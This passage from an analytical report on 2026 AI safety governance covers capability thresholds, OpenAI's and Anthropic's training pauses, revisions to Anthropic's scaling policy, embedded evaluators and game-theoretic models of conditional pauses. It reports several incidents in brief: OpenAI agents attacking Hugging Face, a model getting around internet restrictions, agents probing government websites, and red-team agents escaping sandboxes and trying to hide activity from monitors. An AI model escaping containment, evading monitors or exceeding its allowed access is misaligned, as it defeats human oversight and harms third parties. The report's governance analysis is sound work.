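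Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments start with two cheap steps, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking their working relationships with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Research by Chatham House, a British think tank, found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than beforehand. Governments should also revise the scenarios and ratings at agreed signposts, and could share the scenarios with allies because they come from published sources.

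These recommendations are sensible even if the ratings prove wrong, since naming a lead institution costs little. The method is less helpful for expensive capabilities, because it identifies what a government should have without specifying what should trigger the spending. It also does not measure what any particular government can already do.

### When models reached the thresholds

Developers have had more practice than governments. In four cases, a model had reached a capability threshold, or might have, and the company applied the safeguards its framework required for that threshold.

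| Model | Threshold | Company's finding | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for help with making weapons of mass destruction | Could not rule it out | Released with the safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | "High" in biology and chemistry | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Released with the safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), February 2026 | "High" in cybersecurity | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Released with the safeguards |
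| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out on 6 August; reached by 1 September | Delayed, then released on 3 September |

Anthropic's threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but after testing it could not rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

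OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached the "High" threshold in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in June, as its models approached that threshold, the company set out how it was strengthening its safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts. Outside red-teaming had begun in May, so these safeguards had at least two months of testing before they were needed.

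Google DeepMind uses a lower "alert threshold" to start preparations earlier. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the capability level above it. It responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI also prepared in advance for stronger cyber capabilities. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned to train future models to avoid malicious use, hire red teams, and set up a system to limit certain capabilities to known partners. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High", and it strengthened its safeguards with each later launch. The first sign of a "Critical" model came only six months after the February release.

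In these three early cases, the companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous, so their declarations are poor evidence of what the models could do.

### The "Critical" finding on GPT-6 Astra

The response to GPT-6 Astra was more burdensome. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

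On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. The next day it announced it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios notes that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place. This is the clearest case of a preset threshold leading to a pause.

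OpenAI then gathered more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra might have seen the answers to ExploitBench in training, so the company did not rely on the model's perfect score and built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. During this test, the model also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts found that Astra could break through the protections of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that the model met the threshold. This conclusion still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system.

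OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The company had trained Astra to refuse more requests for harmful cyber assistance. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software had to catch harmful requests that Astra did not refuse. Only a small group of testers initially received access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

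Four weeks passed between the first finding and the release. Because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, it had 26 days to strengthen its safeguards before it concluded that the danger was real. If it had waited for proof, it would have had to delay the release further or prepare in two days.

The threshold worked less well for risks inside the company. A model that can attack other systems is dangerous during testing as well as after release, but OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools only after it made its finding, when the model already existed. OpenAI could have required this monitoring for any model at the "High" level, so that it was in place before anyone knew whether Astra was "Critical".

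### The slowdowns of 2026

The Astra finding coincided with a series of incidents, so separating the causes requires the companies' own explanations. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Cause, by the company's account | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Mainly the incident | After two weeks |
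| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | The "Critical" threshold | Gradually, as each activity met the controls |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | The incident and the possible "Critical" finding | 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A new incident | 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A judgement that its safeguards should improve | January 2027 at the earliest |

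After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each activity separately before allowing it to resume. That month it also reported that other incidents had led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks.

OpenAI attributed its slower pace in August to the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary finding on Astra. *Path to Astra* presents the two-week training pause specifically as a response to the attack. Astra played no part in the attack, which happened before OpenAI had judged any model to be "Critical". The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it set stricter requirements for the training environment and looked for more evidence of alignment. Smaller training runs continued, and some experimental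 runs were still on hold when the large run restarted.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on the models it offers to customers would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but had not applied them where the agents were working. Its monitoring also focused on the research it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The main problem was that the response applied in too few places, which a more accurate capability test would not have fixed.

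OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects this decision to both the attack and the Astra finding. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and combined safeguards for training and release.

OpenAI's September pause followed the run that took two and a half hours to stop. The model was doing an ordinary search exercise and was supposed to have no live internet access. OpenAI's safety case, a written argument that the system was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption proved false, so OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

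Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. That timing explains why some readers thought the website incidents caused the pause. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the failed internet restrictions. No model crossed a capability threshold in either account.

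OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which must be counted from 20 September, when the first run stopped. The company decided on the wider pause later, so that pause was probably shorter. OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers were concerned about the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That decision was based on how the model behaved, and a model can behave badly without being more capable than its predecessor.

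### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, which says Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

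*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the decision to delay training was proactive. Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause from its policy in February, so the delay did not follow from an old promise. The company set a higher standard, found that it did not meet it, and waited. This resembles a conditional strategy because the work depends on a condition, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay from a published trigger.

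A capability evaluation could not have caused this delay, because nobody can test a model before training it. At that stage, a plan has to rely on something else, such as the amount of compute the developer intends to use, a forecast from earlier models, or the state of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic used the state of its safeguards, which is a good choice for security against theft because a company can assess its defences before the new model exists.

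Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If an indicator doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks and by about 6 percent in 11 days. Growth during either delay would therefore be much smaller than the eightfold buffer calculated earlier for a developer that had prepared nothing. The delays could be long enough to repair known weaknesses but not to develop a new kind of safeguard. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though many things can move a price in one day.

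Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* claims that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. ABC News and Lotz describe only the delay in pretraining, so this claim needs confirmation. Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period before new models may help with research on their successors.

### Conditions for starting again

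A plan for pausing also needs a condition for resuming. Before ending its September pause, OpenAI said it had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its internet restrictions and carry out more red-teaming. It said it would never resume training the model that had got around the restrictions, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

During red-teaming, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape its research environments, and they found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the live internet. The company repaired these and barred internet access before it restarted training. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found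 further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

However, a promise to carry out red-teaming does not set a standard for passing. OpenAI could have set one by, for example, committing to resume only after 59 consecutive serious escape attempts had failed. This standard, calculated earlier for the simulated network attack, works only if the attempts are independent and as skilled as real ones. The company would also have had to justify it before seeing the results.

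Anthropic's condition is looser. The company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by January. This allows it to account for problems it did not foresee, but it could also declare itself satisfied because waiting has become expensive. It could reduce this risk by publishing the security measures it wants to complete and the alignment results it expects.

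Both companies now want governments to require that safeguards keep pace with capabilities. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive thresholds. Such a rule would have covered the Astra finding, but the Hugging Face attack and the September incident exposed containment failures that a capability score does not measure. A law would also need triggers based on incidents, such as a duty to stop a run when a model gets past a security boundary. OpenAI has moved in this direction by asking California to require developers to monitor their models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

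## Why commitments are kept or dropped

In 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra as its framework required, while Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. Each company had written its own promise and could rewrite it at any time. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends largely on whether it stands to lose more by keeping it or by breaking it.

### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), explained why a government may abandon a good plan even if it has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain. It can announce that it will not build dams there, but once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice. People who foresee this will build anyway. The problem, called *time inconsistency*, is that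 a plan that was best when announced is no longer best for its author when it is time to carry it out.

A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer gains 5 units from promising to pause if its model reaches a dangerous capability, because the promise attracts staff and reassures regulators. The chance that the model reaches the capability is 30 percent, and a pause would then cost the developer 12. Making the promise and keeping it is worth 1.4 on average:

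5 − 0.3 × 12 = 1.4

By the time the trigger is met, however, the developer has already received its 5 units. It would lose 12 units by pausing and might lose 4 in trust by breaking the promise, so it carries on. If staff and regulators expect this, they give it no credit for the promise, and it misses the 1.4 units it could have gained. The developer would therefore be better off if something made it lose more than 12 units by breaking the promise. Everyone who relies on the promise would benefit too, since the plan in the worked example needed a reliability of about 88.5 percent to beat an immediate restriction.

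A developer may also drop a promise because it has learned the promise was a mistake. Outsiders find this hard to distinguish from time inconsistency, because in both cases they see a company abandon a burdensome promise as the time to keep it approaches. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's policy is about which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. More dangerous capabilities required stricter safeguards. In bold type, the company committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It added in a footnote that dangerous models at other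 companies would not excuse dangerous models of its own.

Anthropic promoted this commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in support of a British government proposal, the company called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

The promise had an escape clause, which Anthropic later broadened. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to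 regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of July 2026, lists eight revisions.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; doubled the maximum time between tests to six months; dropped a fixed sixfold buffer |
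| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the general commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
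| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gave an oversight trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again; limited who must receive fully unredacted risk reports |

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter, and Anthropic gave reasons for the others. It argued, for example, that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. But several changes also gave outsiders less to check. Version 2.2 was also awkwardly timed, because it narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first put the standard into effect. The company justified the change by saying that people trying to make weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to obtain stolen weights. This argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing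 if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. But it turned two of the old policy's requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One was to protect the weights of more capable models against state-level attackers. The other was to make a strong case that AI that automates research is safe.

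Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. The company grades itself on these goals, but they are not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

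A duty to pause remains in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
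| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and some competitors have weak safeguards | No required delay |

The last situation is the most likely, given how close the leading companies are to one another. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the company now adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It used this option in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining. But Anthropic has not promised to pause in these circumstances, so it would not break a commitment by continuing.

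### Anthropic's and Karnofsky's reasons

Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The promise had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons advice, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the company had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and its test results were too ambiguous for that. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, but this was little evidence of whether the risk was high or low. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

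Anthropic also thought policymakers in Washington were more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and doubted that a company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, was more critical of the old policy. He thought unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea and wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of making them. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could not reach the expected level of security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something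 equally drastic. He expected that a unilateral pause in the political climate of 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have very damaging consequences, so staff had an incentive to conclude that it had not. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, because people work towards them instead of looking for ways around them. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but is not confident that anyone can specify them well in advance.

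The worry about incentives is reasonable, but having an independent tester decide whether the threshold had been crossed would address it while keeping the promise. A goal that Anthropic chooses because it is achievable also may not be enough to make its models safe.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics complain that Anthropic benefited from appearing to have bound itself to its policy. They mostly accept that the company could change the policy, since every version allowed for revisions. Mowshowitz collects evidence that the company gave this impression of being bound in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When someone objected that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the relevant sentence in bold. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong,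 recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger later said he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what, or which decisions had depended on it. But the first policy's wording supports the critics, because it used "commit" and "pause" in the same sentence and mentioned no requirement that rivals do the same.

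Habryka still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considers unworkable. He and Mowshowitz distinguish the decision to break a promise from accountability for having made it. Mowshowitz welcomes the company's honesty in announcing the change before it had to pause, but now regards its commitments as statements of intent. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay to pretraining announced in November is some evidence against his view, but it may be too short to meet his test.

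Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency. They prefer the third option, and even before the change they thought a pause was unlikely. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without offering anything in return, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could keep regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval before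 it releases a highly capable model.

Anthropic's account contains both learning and time inconsistency. The company seems to have been surprised by how ambiguous the test results were. But it gave competition as its main reason for dropping the commitment, and it had foreseen competition in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too, specifically to avoid a "race to the bottom". The main change by 2026 was that a pause looked closer and more expensive, as the theory of time inconsistency would predict.

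### Thresholds that move as models approach them

A company can keep the wording of its promise and still avoid acting on it by changing the threshold that triggers action. Anthropic's first policy required level 3 safeguards for a model that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require level 3 safeguards.

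Anthropic raised its threshold for automated AI research close to the time when it would have mattered. The threshold originally covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out increasingly depended on subjective judgement. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much more demanding one, doubling the pace of AI progress.

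Anthropic revised that standard in April and again in July. Under the July revision, a model would not meet it if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. Anthropic did not concede that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, but it still carried out part of the response to a crossing by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

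Some advocates of a pause propose "retroactive if-then commitments" as a remedy. They argue that a cautious person writing a commitment in 2020 would have demanded a pause once AI models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in tests. The advocates conclude that developers should act as if they had made that commitment, and stop until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the developers have put them in place. The argument relies on people's real tendency to get used to each new ability and forget that it would once have alarmed them.

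The best reply to the retroactive argument is that early thresholds were poor proxies. People in 2020 might have assumed that a model able to deceive a tester could also carry out a long plan against its developer, but the two abilities can arrive years apart. Anthropic's change to the autonomy threshold rests on this kind of reasoning. The argument is also vulnerable to hindsight. Its supporters can choose imaginary promises whose conditions they already know were met, so promises that companies wrote down are a fairer test.

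But any developer can call an inconvenient threshold a poor proxy. Suppose half of all thresholds are poor proxies, and that an honest developer revises only those while an opportunistic one revises every threshold its models approach. An observer who initially thinks the two kinds equally likely should put the chance of opportunism at 67 percent after one revision, 80 percent after two and 89 percent after three. If an independent body confirmed each time that the old threshold was a poor proxy, the revisions would not be evidence of opportunism, because an honest developer would have made them too.

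A plan can prepare for this dispute by stating why a threshold matters and what findings would discredit it. It can also require the old response to stay in force until an outside reviewer accepts the new threshold.

### How companies score on their promises

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the policy's first year and reported a few shortfalls. It completed one set of evaluations three days late and replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. The company judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. Its remedies included better tracking, but it also loosened the rules by extending the testing interval and dropping the fixed buffer.

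In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The researchers used a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

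A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. The company may still have complied, because companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check many of the promises than that companies ignored them. The assessment of twelve frontier safety frameworks described earlier scored what companies had written rather than what they did.

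Neither kind of score helps much in predicting whether a company would pause. Most of the White House commitments, such as publishing reports on models and inviting people to report flaws, are easy to keep compared with giving up months of development. A company could therefore have an excellent record on them and still break a promise to pause.

### Two public precedents

Putting a response into law does not guarantee that it will happen. In 1997 the United States Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for the fees that doctors receive from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. If spending on doctors' services grew faster than a target linked to the economy, the formula cut the fees. A cut of about 5 percent took effect in 2002. Doctors objected, and from 2003 Congress passed 17 laws overriding the cuts. These laws mostly postponed the savings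 instead of cancelling them, so the next cut became larger and harder to accept. By spring 2015 it had reached about 21 percent, and Congress repealed the formula.

The trigger worked every time and the calculation was automatic, but the legislature that made the rule could also suspend it. A similar problem could arise with AI if a developer puts off safeguards while its models improve, because the pause needed to catch up would become longer and more expensive, and so harder to carry out than a series of small responses.

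In August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8 percent, the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. Its forecasts implied that the fall would take about three years, but unemployment was below 7 percent by early 2014. By then the Bank had replaced the guidance with a broader assessment of spare capacity in the economy.

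The Bank had said from the start that unemployment reaching 7 percent would not automatically lead to a rate rise, so it broke no promise. It had used unemployment as a proxy for spare capacity, and unemployment fell much faster than expected. Inflation then dropped to around zero in 2015, which suggests that the Bank was right not to raise rates immediately. The case supports the "poor proxy" reply, but a central bank can correct an interest rate that turns out to be too low, while a developer that wrongly dismisses a threshold for biological weapons may not be able to repair the damage.

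### Ways to make a promise binding

In the earlier example, a means of binding has to raise the penalty for breaking the promise from 4 to more than 12. It also has to make a breach visible, since a penalty has no effect if nobody notices the breach.

| Means | What makes breaking the promise costly | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Embarrassment and lost trust | Revise the promise and explain why |
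| Legal duty to follow its own framework | Fines and lawsuits | Revise the framework first |
| Outside audit | A critical finding by an independent expert | Restrict what the auditor examines |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who can see decisions as they happen | Withhold access or remove findings from reports |

Anthropic's Roadmap relies mainly on publication to hold the company to its goals. This can work for moderately demanding goals, and by April 2026 the company had reported achieving two of them. But embarrassment is a limited incentive, since Anthropic kept the change in version 3.0 despite severe criticism.

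California's SB 53 gives legal force to the frameworks that large frontier developers must publish, because the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who report serious dangers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the fine would matter less to it than the lawsuit and the publicity.

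The law holds a company only to its current framework. A developer can make a material change if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0, so this rule would not have prevented the removal of the pause. The company also meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework. Mowshowitz complains that this lets it have one document for the law and another "for real". A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably has little direct legal force.

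Outside audits could reveal whether a company's judgements are sound. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trust cannot veto the removal of a promise.

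### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. These evaluators could see both a company's decisions and how it reached them. Anthropic has compared them to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to the original proposal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may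 say publicly whether it considers the removals justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need its permission to publish.

An evaluator's independence is harder to establish when the company being evaluated pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would fund its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An AI company can also end a voluntary arrangement, whereas bank inspectors have a legal right to be inside the bank.

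OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

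OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful protection, but Apollo may still be unable to publish an employee's warning when no document supports it yet, which is when the warning is most valuable.

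Mowshowitz finds a similar gap across the industry and attributes it partly to companies' wish to protect intellectual property. This is a legitimate reason to restrict some technical details, but a weaker reason to hide whether a company met its own conditions for continuing, because an evaluator could usually report that without revealing how a model works.

### Whether anyone can check a pause

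Even a sincere promise to pause is of limited use to outsiders if they cannot tell whether the company has paused. They can see when a company releases a model, but not what it is training. A developer could stop its largest training run and move the computing power to smaller experiments, or continue to improve an existing model through reinforcement learning. It could also describe an ordinary delay, caused by late chips or a failed run, as a safety measure, and gain trust for pausing without giving anything up.

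The objection applies to the 2026 slowdowns, most of which the public knows about from the companies themselves. Outsiders would have struggled to discover on their own that OpenAI continued its smaller runs in August, and Anthropic's delay to pretraining does not by itself rule out other work that makes models more capable.

A developer can make a pause easier to check by specifying which kinds of training will stop, how much computing power any remaining run may use, and what evidence would allow training to resume. An embedded evaluator could then compare these terms with records of which jobs ran on the company's chips, and interview the staff responsible. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development, which could supply much of the information in these records. The evaluator would also need to confirm that the logs were complete, for example by comparing them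 with bills for electricity and rented computers.

These checks can show that training stopped, but not that the company stopped when it should have. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point. An evaluator can judge whether a pause is overdue only if the company has recorded its conditions for pausing before the model meets them.

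## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. A developer can allow for competition by making its rivals' conduct part of the trigger, as in "we will stop if the others stop". Rodriguez (2026) explains the appeal in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. No company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown.

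### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each have to decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 each | Developer 0, rival 3 |
| Developer continues | Developer 3, rival 0 | 2 each |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate but needs assurance that the other will too. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is better when:

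4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

Two developers who would both prefer a joint pause may still both continue if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to stop. Greater trust would let them pause without the threat of a penalty, and a developer can build that trust by making a sacrifice. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators credible because it costs money, compromises confidentiality and restricts managers.

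Now suppose a developer that continues alone gets 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever the rival does. Both developers continue and get 2 each, although they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a bare promise fails because each side would gain by breaking it. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of F, pausing is better when:

p > 2 − F

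A penalty of 1 or less achieves nothing. A penalty of 1.5 makes pausing worthwhile if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause, and a penalty above 2 makes it worthwhile whatever the rival does. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

More rivals make agreement harder. If a developer has four rivals, each 90 percent likely to pause and deciding independently, the chance that all four pause is about 66 percent. If one defector is enough to make the pause fail, that is just below the two-thirds required in the assurance game.

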